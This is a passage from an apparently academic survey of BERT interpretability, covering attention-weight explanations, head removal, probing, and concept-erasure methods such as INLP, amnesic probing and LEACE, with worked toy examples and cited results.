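where $f(x_j)$ is the vector for token $j$ after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. The size of a token's contribution is therefore $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, which can be small even when $\alpha_{ij}$ is large. In this invented example, a head computes its output for "eat" from only two tokens.

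| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Its length | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 |
| fish | 0.2 | (4, −3) | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 |

SEP has four times the attention weight of "fish", but "fish" contributes two and a half times as much to the head's output. The high weight on SEP still matters because it keeps that output small. If all the weight were on "fish", the output would have a length of 5 instead of about 1.1.

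Vector lengths within a head of BERT-base can differ tenfold, but this is unusual. In the head where they varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, while in a typical head they varied by about 22% around the average. For SEP, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that put more weight on SEP tended to give it a shorter vector. After correction for vector length, SEP, CLS and punctuation generally contributed little. The short vectors also explain the small effect that Clark and colleagues measured, because the effect of slightly changing a weight is proportional to the length of the vector it multiplies.

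Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter transformed vectors. The correlation between frequency rank and vector length was 0.75, while attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06).

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales improves on the raw weight but still measures only one head's output. Two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel. The layer also adds the outputs of its other heads and the token's input vector, and later layers may not use the result.

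### Whether attention explains a prediction

The best-known dispute about attention concerns older and simpler models than BERT. In a typical text classifier of the time, an LSTM computes a vector for each word, a single attention layer averages these vectors, and an output layer classifies the average. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, made an argument that runs roughly as follows:

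1. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter.
2. Very different weights should also produce a different prediction. Otherwise, they would explain the original prediction equally well.
3. LSTM classifiers often fail both tests.
4. Their attention weights therefore do not reliably explain their predictions.

Jain and Wallace ranked the words by how strongly the output responds to a small change in each one, then compared this ranking with the attention weights. The average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the task. They got similar results when they deleted words one at a time. In a simpler model, which takes a weighted average of separate word vectors instead of using an LSTM, the correlation was between 0.48 and 0.84.

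To test the second premise, they kept a trained model fixed and changed its attention weights for one text at a time. In one negative film review, the model put a high weight on "waste", but moving that weight to "was" did not change the prediction. They could often find alternative weights that left the prediction the same. One exception was a model that detected diabetes in hospital notes, where changing the weights usually did change the prediction, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

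Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but rejected the second test because Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights by hand without showing that any model would produce the replacements. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all its others. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have several valid explanations, so finding another set of weights does not make the original set wrong.

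They ran their own tests on the same kind of LSTM. On two news datasets, fixing all the weights to be equal lowered F1 by less than one point, so those datasets could not show much about attention either way. On others, they trained a second model $a$ to imitate the predictions $\hat{y}_b$ of the original model $b$ while using attention weights as different as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

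TVD measures how far apart the predictions are, KL measures how far apart the attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. On film reviews, one such model had very different weights from the original but almost the same F1 (0.905 against 0.902). Different weights can therefore support the same predictions, as Jain and Wallace had claimed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes every word separately. The network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. They concluded that ordinary training puts high weights on informative words.

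This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but it does not show that the original LSTM relied on those words. An LSTM's vector for "was" can contain information about "waste" a few words away. The imitator's weights may therefore correctly show which vectors it used but be misleading about which words mattered. The imitator is also a different model with different parameters, so its weights do not show whether the original model's weights explain the original's predictions.

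Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided part of this problem by asking only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest and recorded whether the classification changed. In models that apply attention first to words and then to sentences, 84 to 90% of texts kept the same classification both when the sentence with the highest weight was removed and when a random one was. When only one of the two removals changed the classification, it was usually the removal of the sentence with the highest weight.

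They next removed vectors in different orders until the decision changed. Ordering them by attention weight took fewer removals than a random order. But in 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, ordering them by gradients took fewer removals than ordering by attention weight for more than half of the texts. In models with no encoder to mix information between words, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better.

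None of these three studies tested BERT, and Serrano and Smith warned that attention with several heads might behave differently. The problem may well be worse in BERT, because the classifiers had one attention layer close to the output, while BERT-base has twelve, and from the second layer on, the vectors being weighed already mix information from many words. For example, a high weight on "fish" in layer 8 is a weight on the vector at that position, which may contain a lot of information about "penguins".

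Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which describe what the model did. Jain and Wallace wanted faithful explanations. Clark and colleagues replied that they were studying what BERT had learned, so an attention head that follows direct objects is an interesting finding even if BERT does not use it for a particular task.

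Later work did not settle the matter. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments, and cites an overview that found the answer depends heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a more practical objection from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers focus on attention when other methods already measure how much each input word matters.

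### Removing heads

Removing a head tests more directly whether it matters. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and then replaced one head's output at a time with zeros. For most heads, this made little difference. They also tested one layer at a time, keeping only its best head and removing the other eleven. The largest loss was about one percentage point, and none of the losses was statistically significant.

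To remove heads from several layers together, they multiplied each head's output by a switch $\xi_h$, which is normally 1, and estimated how sensitive the loss was to it:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

They removed the heads with the lowest $I_h$ first. They could remove about 40% of BERT's heads (58 of 144) without a noticeable loss on MNLI, but accuracy fell sharply soon after that point. The limit was around 50% for judging grammaticality and paraphrases, and 60% for sentiment.

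Michel and colleagues describe a head that can be removed alone as "redundant given the rest of the model", which does not mean that the head does nothing. If two heads both pass information about the subject to the verb, removing either one does not harm the prediction, because the other still passes it on, but removing both could ruin it. The sharp fall in performance after 40% of heads are removed suggests that many heads which look unnecessary on their own are needed as a group.

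The result also applies only to average accuracy on one task. If a head determines the answer for only one example in a hundred, removing it can lower accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if it is essential for those examples. A model fine-tuned on MNLI may also not need heads that helped BERT predict masked words.

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads more gently, by giving every token the same weight, so each head still passed on an average of the whole input. Some models improved. Disabling every head in the first layer raised accuracy on RTE, a small inference dataset, by 3.2 points. This was the best result of many trials, so part of the gain may be chance.

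Their experiment also shows why a pattern in a head's weights should be checked by disabling the head. Two of BERT's 144 heads put unusually high weight on links between a word and its semantic roles, such as the one between "agitated" and "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any task they tested. Two other heads, which put high weights on words that occurred in both sentences, mattered for RTE and for a task that scores the similarity of two sentences. For these heads, the pattern and the effect of removal agree, which is much better evidence than the pattern alone that the fine-tuned models compare sentences word by word.

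### Local and global attention in newer encoders

Recent papers still treat the question as open. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) calls the faithfulness of attention weights "contested" and proposes an architecture that separates the output of attention from that of the feed-forward networks, which makes the effect of attention easier to isolate. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) regards attention weights as a source of hypotheses that researchers must test by removing heads.

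A local attention layer in ModernBERT cannot link distant words directly, but those words may still affect each other, because information can travel up to 64 positions in one local layer and another 64 in the next.

Weights are also harder to compare between layers. In a text of 8,192 tokens, a weight of 0.01 is about 80 times an even share in a global layer but only slightly more than an even share in a local one. In a long text, most tokens in a local layer cannot attend to SEP, so a head there would have to attend to another token, such as a comma, to have no effect.

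*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies a version of ModernBERT-large that chooses between several options described in its input. The paper blocks, removes or replaces attention between particular kinds of token, such as an option's name and its description, in addition to inspecting the weights. The model has 10 global and 18 local attention layers, but the inputs average 101 tokens, so even the local layers can attend to most of the text. The same is true in most tests of grammar.

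## Whether the model uses what it encodes

Probes can find properties that a model did not need to learn, so researchers test separately whether the model uses a property such as grammatical number. They change the property inside the model's vectors, or train a new model without access to it, and measure the effect on the output. Disabling an attention head shows whether BERT needs that head, but not whether it needs the property, which may affect a prediction through many heads at once.

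### Properties the task never required

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), the study Belinkov described on this point, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained sentence encoders on the inference task MNLI. They trained one set on only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task, and a second set on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then froze all the encoders and trained probes to tell past-tense sentences from present-tense ones.

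The probes did about equally well on both sets. For an LSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence, accuracy was 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on ordinary ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was also similar across the two sets for the number of the subject (78.8% and 79.5%) and of the object (75.5% and 76.1%).

Much of this information came from the encoders' initial GloVe word vectors. When the encoders started with random vectors instead, the two scores for tense were 63.1% and 63.8%. Tense may therefore have been useful for training the GloVe vectors, even though it was useless for the later task.

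To rule out such help, Ravichander and colleagues also made up a task with strings of letters. One string "follows from" another if both begin with the same letter, "a" or "b". In a random half of the strings, they inserted a "c" after the first letter, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" from the encoder's vectors well above chance. When the encoder had smaller vectors, its accuracy on the main task stayed about the same, but the "c" became harder to detect. An encoder with spare capacity evidently retains details of its input that the task does not require.

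None of these encoders was a transformer. BERT is also a less clear case, because filling in missing words probably requires information about almost every property of language at some point. Even so, BERT may not use a particular property in a particular layer or for a particular prediction.

### Projecting out a direction

The most direct test is to erase the property and see whether the model gets worse. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), uses probes to do this. Suppose a linear classifier tells plural nouns from singular ones by the sign of $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is a word's vector and $w$ is the classifier's weight vector. The classifier uses only the part of $h$ that lies along $w$, so subtracting that part makes the classifier useless:

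$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

In this invented example, vectors have two numbers and the classifier has learned $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1.

| Word | Vector | $w \cdot h$ | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| penguins | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| penguin | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| boats | (0.4, 2.2) | 2 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| boat | (−2, −1) | −2 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

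After the projection, "penguins" and "penguin" are indistinguishable, but both still differ from "boat". The method is named after the nullspace of $w$, which is the set of vectors that $w$ scores as zero.

One round is enough here, but in a space of 768 dimensions, a second classifier trained on the projected vectors can usually find another direction that separates the classes. INLP therefore keeps training new classifiers and projecting out their directions until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label. For a property with many labels, each round removes up to one direction per label.

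### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which properties BERT-base uses to predict words. They masked a word, took the final vector at its position, erased one property from that vector and passed the result to the layer that predicts the word. If BERT uses the property, its predictions should get worse.

They added two controls, because almost any damage to a vector can harm predictions. The first removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. The second restores the property as an extra input, a short learned vector for each label, and retrains the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss. Without any erasure, BERT predicted 57.0% of words correctly in the data for the first three properties and 57.7% in the data for the others. The last three columns show its accuracy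 under each condition.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Random directions | Property erased | Property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 71.2 | 11.4 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 20.5 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 13.2 | 675 | 24.7 | 6.0 | 59.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 31.8 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 | 66.5 |
| Entity type | 90.7 | 86.1 | 95 | 56.9 | 48.4 | 60.4 |
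| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 | 61.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 60.8 |

The clearest result came from erasing information about the 12 broad parts of speech, which lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 24 points. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by about two. A probe could find the start of a phrase 85.5% of the time, but erasing this information barely changed BERT's predictions.

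The row for grammatical relations can't show whether BERT uses them. BERT-base's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 820 directions leaves only zeros, and BERT then makes the same prediction for every gap. Restoring a property is also a generous control, because a label such as "determiner" adds information about the missing word that BERT previously had to predict from context. This is why accuracy often ends up above its original level.

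Erasing the broad parts of speech affected some words more than others. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT began to predict content words where grammatical ones belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and". This is some evidence that the erasure removed grammatical information and did not just add noise, since there is no particular reason for noise to turn conjunctions into verbs.

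Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the words visible, so BERT only had to reproduce them. Across the six properties, they found almost no rank correlation (about 0.09) between a probe's accuracy and BERT's accuracy after the erasure. They concluded that probes are a poor guide to what a model uses.

But raw probe accuracy is misleading here because it ignores how easy each property is to guess. With visible words, the probe for entity types scored 93.5%, but always answering "not a name" scores 86.1%. The probe for grammatical relations scored only 76.0%, but always giving the most common label scores 11.4%. If the properties are ranked by how far the probe beats the most common label, the correlation with the loss of accuracy is about 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish either this correlation or the one for raw accuracy. INLP also removes more directions for properties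 with more labels, which could itself increase the loss. The result for phrase boundaries shows that a probe can detect a property that is unimportant to a prediction, but not that probe scores are unrelated to use in general.

### Erasing a property from one layer at a time

The same method can test the claim that BERT's layers follow the order of a classical pipeline. Elazar and colleagues erased a property at one layer, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from erasing random directions. When the words were unmasked, broad part of speech mattered most at layer 11 of 12, where erasing it lowered accuracy by 41 points. The pipeline account places part of speech in the lowest layers. Entity type also mattered most at layer 11, which fits the account better.

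These results are compatible with BERT computing part of speech in early layers and using it in later ones. Later layers can also restore erased information. Probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual for part of speech after an erasure in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points lower after an erasure in a higher layer. A large effect at layer 11 may therefore be partly due to how few layers remain to restore the information.

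With masked words, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately from the masked position only in the last few layers. The effect at layer 3 probably comes from the surrounding words, because the erasure changed their vectors too. Since masked and visible words differ in these ways, probing results for one may not hold for the other. Most probing studies use visible words, while BERT's pretraining depends mainly on masked ones.

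### Collateral damage and more precise erasure

INLP often removes hundreds of directions, some of which may have little to do with the property. *Mean projection*, a less destructive method, uses the average vector of each class to find the directions to remove. In the example above, the average plural is (1.2, 1.6) and the average singular is (−1.2, −1.6). The line between them runs along $w$, so the averages give the right direction without a classifier. Mean projection removes one such direction per class in a single step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that it blocked linear classifiers about as well as INLP on word vectors and disturbed the rest of the space less.

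In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can beat a fixed guess, under any of the usual training losses, if and only if every class has the same average vector. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average score over a class's examples equals its score for the class's average vector. If all classes share that vector, they also share the same average score, and varying the scores around it cannot lower the loss.

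Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the mean squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the vectors. The matrix $W$ rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the directions in which the class averages differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For 18 parts of speech in BERT-base, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than always guessing the most common label.

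Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the amnesic experiments on three of the six properties. The table gives accuracy in predicting masked words, which was 57.0% before any erasure. The random control removes as many directions as LEACE does.

| Property erased | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE | Random control |
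|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 17.0 | 44.6 | 48.2 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.9 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 56.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 33.3 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 56.7 |

All three properties still matter, but much less than the first experiments with INLP suggested. For the 12 broad parts of speech, the loss is 24 points with INLP but 7 to 8 points with the other two methods, about a third as much.

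In this repetition, removing random directions did more harm than INLP for two of the three properties, so Dobrzeniecka and colleagues argued that INLP gives no evidence of use for those two. But their own figures suggest a problem with the control. For the 45 tags, INLP's classifiers produced 900 directions, but many overlapped, so removing them took only 440 dimensions from the vectors. Random directions are almost always linearly independent until they span the whole space, so removing 900 of them erased all 768 dimensions.

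The new random control may instead change the vectors too little. Removing a few randomly chosen directions left BERT's vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 to the originals, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 after LEACE. A fairer control would change the vectors as much as the erasure does, not just remove the same number of directions.

Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, leaving the input words visible. LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, which agrees with Elazar and colleagues. In the same test, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. The layer 11 result is more believable now that two methods support it.

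### Nonlinear traces

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and BERT's layers are not linear. Suppose that along some direction, singular nouns sit equally often at −1 and +1, and plural nouns sit at 0. Both classes average 0, so LEACE would change nothing and a linear probe would fail. A feed-forward network could still compute the distance from zero and separate singular from plural perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues saw a less extreme case with GloVe vectors. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier could no longer distinguish male-associated words from female-associated ones (49.3% accuracy), but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

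If erasure has no effect, the model may still be using a trace of the property that the method did not remove. *Shielded Representations* (2023) removes some of these traces by using gradients from a nonlinear probe to guide the erasure. But Belrose and colleagues report that erasure designed for one kind of nonlinear classifier tends not to work against others. They suspect that no practical method could block every classifier without destroying the vectors.

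The linear guarantee also covers only average losses over a whole dataset. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may still rank examples by class even when the class averages are equal. A property could also be unreadable over all nouns but still readable among, say, the names of animals.

### Vectors that BERT would never produce

Erasure may also create vectors unlike any the later layers have processed before. In the example with penguins and boats, both forms of "penguin" ended up at (0.8, −0.6), where no real word had been. BERT's layers may handle a noun poorly when its vector is neither singular nor plural, and predictions would then get worse even if the layers did not use number.

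A result for decoders partly supports this objection. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part of speech at every layer of Pythia 12B and measured how many bits the model then needed to encode each byte of text. The figure rose from 0.62 to 3.20. Random erasure raised it only to 0.63, so the erased part-of-speech directions clearly affect the model's predictions. But a baseline that uses only token frequencies needs 2.66 bits, and a model that had lost only its information about part of speech should still beat that baseline. The size of the increase therefore can't measure how much the model relies on part of speech.

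Making the smallest possible edit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An erasure test therefore gives good evidence that *something* in the erased directions affects the output, but it is a much less reliable measure of how important the property is.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Researchers can also change the value of a property and check whether the model makes the error expected from the new value. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, used sentences such as "the skater the officers love [gap] happy". The gap needs "is", to agree with "skater". If BERT treated the gap as part of the relative clause "the officers love", it should be more likely to predict "are".

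They first used INLP to find eight directions, one per round, that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. All the training sentences were in the past tense, so that the directions would not pick up singular and plural verb forms. Some of the outside words came from sentences with similar wording but no relative clause, such as "my cousin liked the book and hated movies".

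Instead of deleting the part of the gap's vector that lies along these directions, they set its sign. With $h^{N}$ for what remains after the projection, and each $w$ scaled to length 1, the two edited vectors are

$$h^{+} = h^{N} + \alpha \sum_{w} |w \cdot h|\, w \qquad\qquad h^{-} = h^{N} - \alpha \sum_{w} |w \cdot h|\, w$$

All eight classifiers place $h^{+}$ inside the clause and $h^{-}$ outside it. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. In the earlier example, reversing the sign for "penguins" with $\alpha = 1$ gives (−0.4, −2.2), the vector for "penguin".

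Before any edit, the wrong verb received an average of 8% of the probability BERT-base divided between "is" and "are". The edit that placed the gap inside the relative clause raised this share by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest increase at layer 7. It had no significant effect when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Edits along eight random directions produced only small changes that did not follow the predicted pattern.

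Such edits worked only in the middle layers (5 to 8 in BERT-base and 12 to 17 of 24 in BERT-large), although probes could detect the clause boundary at every layer. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on others but had a weaker effect. BERT therefore seems to have a partly general representation of being inside a relative clause, along with separate information about each type.

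The opposite edit lowered the wrong verb's share by at most 2 points, since there was little left to correct. Among sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb, the edit lowered that share by up to 16 points. This larger drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any disturbance could improve predictions that were chosen for being wrong.

These experiments support a more specific claim than erasure does. General damage might make BERT less accurate, but it would probably not push the verb towards agreeing with the noun inside the clause. The edited vectors may still be unusual. Ravfogel and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$, which in the penguin example would give (−4, −7), far from every word in the table. They report similar trends with other values of $\alpha$. They also warn that a failed edit proves little, since BERT's later layers are not linear and may transform the edited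 vector in ways the method doesn't account for.

### Where number passes from noun to verb

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) returned to erasure in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, but applied it to one word at a time. They used Wikipedia sentences in which BERT has to fill a gap with a singular or plural verb. The task requires the subject's number, and BERT does it well, so BERT must use number somewhere.

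Probes could read number almost perfectly from nouns at every layer. But erasing number from the subject's vector harmed the choice of verb only up to layer 8, while erasing it from the vector at the gap where the verb belongs did so only after layer 9. By then, the information has evidently moved from the noun to the gap. At layer 10, the subject's vector still encodes number, but BERT does not use it there for this prediction.

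Erasure also showed that BERT represents number differently for nouns and verbs. Removing the verb directions from a noun, or the noun directions from the gap, had little effect on the predictions. Yet a single linear probe trained on both kinds of word could read number from either. A researcher who had only that probe's results could easily have concluded that BERT has one shared representation of number. Erasing these mismatched directions is also a better control than erasing random ones, because the mismatched directions are meaningful but belong to the wrong kind of word.

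To find the route the information takes, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention in ranges of layers. Blocking it in one layer had almost no effect. Stopping the gap left for the verb from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and blocking layers 6 to 10 was enough to produce nearly the full loss. Stopping every token from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by up to 40 points, with the greatest loss from layers 2 to 8. Most of the information therefore seems to reach the verb through other words. An attention head that links verbs directly to their subjects, like the one Clark and colleagues found, would show only a small part of this process.

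The 40-point loss may overstate the role of number, because blocking all attention to the subject also hides everything else about it. Still, the erasures and the attention cuts point to roughly the same layers, which is stronger evidence than either method could provide alone.

### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

All the tests so far change a model that has already been trained. Training a new model under different conditions can show whether it needs a certain kind of information to learn a task. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pretrained RoBERTa-base on text with the words in each sentence shuffled. The model could learn which words occur together, but not their normal order. In other versions, they kept some stretches of two to four words intact, or drew words at random according to their frequency, which also breaks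 the link between words from the same sentence.

They then fine-tuned each model on unshuffled examples. In PAWS, a model has to decide whether two sentences that share most of their words mean the same thing, so the answer often depends on word order.

| Pretraining text | MNLI | PAWS | QNLI | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.1 | 94.5 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Shuffled, some four-word stretches kept | 83.8 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.5 |
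| Shuffled word by word | 82.6 | 89.7 | 89.1 | 90.4 |
| Random words | 71.9 | 58.6 | 66.9 | 83.2 |
| No pretraining | 65.7 | 56.6 | 62.2 | 82.0 |

Complete shuffling lowered the score by an average of only 3.3 points across the tasks scored by accuracy. Sinha and colleagues concluded that masked-word training succeeds mostly because models learn which words occur together, not because they rediscover the stages of a language pipeline. The poor results from random words support the claim about co-occurrence, since most of the benefit of pretraining disappears when words no longer share a sentence with the words they usually appear with.

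The second half follows less directly. The models saw normal word order during fine-tuning and could have learned what they needed then. The PAWS result suggests that they did, since a model that ignored order could hardly reach 89.7%. The experiment shows that most of these scores do not require pretraining on ordered text, but a normally trained RoBERTa may still reach its scores by using the word order it learned in pretraining.

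Trained probes for syntax also did well on the models pretrained on shuffled sentences, in some cases almost as well as on the normal RoBERTa. When the scores are that close, a probe's score is poor evidence that RoBERTa learned grammar from word order. Some of the probes may be using word meanings to predict which words belong together, as the tests on "Jabberwocky" sentences suggested for the structural probe.

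Tests that use the model's own word predictions instead of a trained probe showed that shuffling made the models worse at syntax. This agrees with what Vigneaux and colleagues found for a RoBERTa trained on shuffled words. Word order in pretraining evidently changes what an encoder learns, even where benchmark scores and some probe results barely change.

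## Why a general-purpose encoder is harder to interpret than a task-specific model

Most experiments on BERT start with a researcher choosing a property, such as part of speech or grammatical number, and testing for it. With a model trained for a single task, researchers can use that task to decide what to explain.

### One sentence, two models

Take the sentence "the play was too long". A sentiment classifier labels it positive or negative. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, built one by adding an output layer to BERT-base and fine-tuning the whole network on film reviews from SST-2. If $h$ is the final CLS vector, the classifier computes

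$$z = \tanh(Wh + b)$$

and turns $z$ into a probability for each label. It was right for 92.4% of the reviews held back for testing.

The result for each review is one number, the probability $p$ that it is negative. To find out which words produced that number, a researcher can delete each word $i$ in turn and measure the change in the log-odds:

$$a_i = \log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} - \log\frac{p(x_{-i})}{1-p(x_{-i})}$$

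Here $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without word $i$. Suppose $p$ is 0.95 for the full sentence, 0.60 without "too" and 0.94 without "play". Then "too" contributes 2.54 and "play" only 0.19. Deleting a word can leave an odd sentence, and other ways of scoring words may give different scores, but they are all meant to explain the same number. The labelled reviews also show how often the classifier is right.

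Pretrained BERT adds CLS and SEP to the sentence and computes seven vectors at each layer. Counting the embedding layer, BERT-base produces 69,888 numbers (13 × 7 × 768), none of which is an answer to a particular question about the sentence. A researcher could ask whether "play" is a noun, whether it is singular, or which word "too" depends on. Each question needs its own labels, probe and baselines, and no test set could show whether the vectors as a whole are correct.

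The argument that BERT is therefore harder to interpret has six premises:

1. BERT has no single output for a researcher to explain.
2. The list of properties it might encode is open-ended.
3. Its features are spread over many numbers in each vector.
4. What a number or direction seems to mean depends on the text the researcher examines.
5. Fine-tuning changes the vectors, so findings about pretrained BERT may not hold for the models people build from it.
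6. Training again with the same recipe can produce a model that behaves differently.

### Many outputs and an open list of questions

BERT does have an output, because its masked language modeling head predicts missing words. If a researcher masks "long" and compares the probabilities of "long" and "short", the log-odds give a single number to explain, as with a task-specific model. Lasri and colleagues traced grammatical number through BERT in this way.

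They had to choose the contrast first, though, because BERT has so many possible outputs. A vocabulary of 30,000 entries allows about 450 million pairs of words at each gap, and different pairs test different things. "Long" against "short" tests meaning, while "long" against "length" mostly tests part of speech. Many applications also discard the MLM head. A search system, for example, compares document vectors, and an explanation of BERT's word predictions may not explain why two vectors are similar.

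A more lasting difficulty is that the list of properties an encoder might represent is open-ended. Even the Holmes benchmark, which covers 66 linguistic phenomena, can only test for properties that someone has labeled. However, this matters mainly to researchers who want a complete account of BERT. Whether an encoder passes gender stereotypes to a particular coreference system is as definite a question as any about sentiment.

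### Features spread over many numbers

A property rarely has its own coordinate. Suppose a two-number vector represents plurality along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and tense along (−0.8, 0.6). A plurality value of 10 gives the vector (6, 8), and a tense value of −7.5 gives (6, −4.5). The first number is 6 in both cases, so a researcher needs both numbers to determine which property is present.

The coordinates of BERT's vectors also overlap a lot. In *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) examined the CLS vector after the extra layer that prepares it for next-sentence prediction. One direction accounted for more than half of the variation between sentences, and three accounted for 76%.

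This spread is a problem mostly for people who interpret one coordinate at a time, since linear probes and concept erasure work with directions. A fine-tuned classifier has the same kind of hidden layers as BERT, but it also has a direction with a known role. With two labels, the difference between the final scores is $(w_{\text{neg}} - w_{\text{pos}}) \cdot z$ plus a constant, so a researcher knows which direction in $z$ decides the label and can work backwards from it. A researcher studying pretrained BERT has to supply the direction.

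### Conclusions that depend on the text examined

One common way to interpret a neuron (here, a single number in a layer's vectors) is to find the sentences that give it the highest values and look for a shared theme. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) tested this method on the same neurons with four collections of text. For a given neuron, the top sentences from different collections could seem like good evidence for different simple concepts. Studying combinations of neurons (directions in the vector space) instead of single neurons did not remove the problem.

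Part of the explanation is that each collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. Suppose a neuron's value is $m + d$, where $m$ measures how strongly a sentence concerns music and $d$ how strongly it concerns dates. In a collection of concert reviews, the ten highest values would probably all belong to sentences about music, so a researcher might call it a music neuron. In a history book, the same neuron would seem to respond to dates.

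BERT is also hard to interpret because its vectors for similar sentences tend to lie near one another. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to have something in common. A reader who finds a theme among them has learned something about that region of the space, but not necessarily about the direction.

The study distinguishes directions that have a consistent meaning only within one dataset from those that keep it across datasets, so it does not conclude that every apparent concept is false. Checking a label on a second, very different dataset takes fairly little work. The same illusion could arise inside a sentiment classifier, but if people apply the classifier only to film reviews, a label that holds for film reviews may be enough. People use BERT on contracts, tweets and medical notes, so a label for one of its directions needs to hold across more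 kinds of text.

### What fine-tuning changes

Researchers who study pretrained BERT often hope to learn about the systems built from it. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi et al., 2020) compared BERT before and after fine-tuning, using probes, experiments that removed parts of the model, and a measure of how similarly two models arrange the same texts. Fine-tuning mainly changed the top layers and did not make BERT lose the linguistic properties tested. Training BERT to parse sentences, though, altered most of the network, while training it on SQuAD and MNLI had much shallower effects. Fine-tuning also changed the vectors less for sentences unlike those in the task's training data.

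Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on several tasks and then trained linear probes on three of the sentence tasks from Conneau and colleagues. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy at detecting whether two neighbouring words have changed places, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

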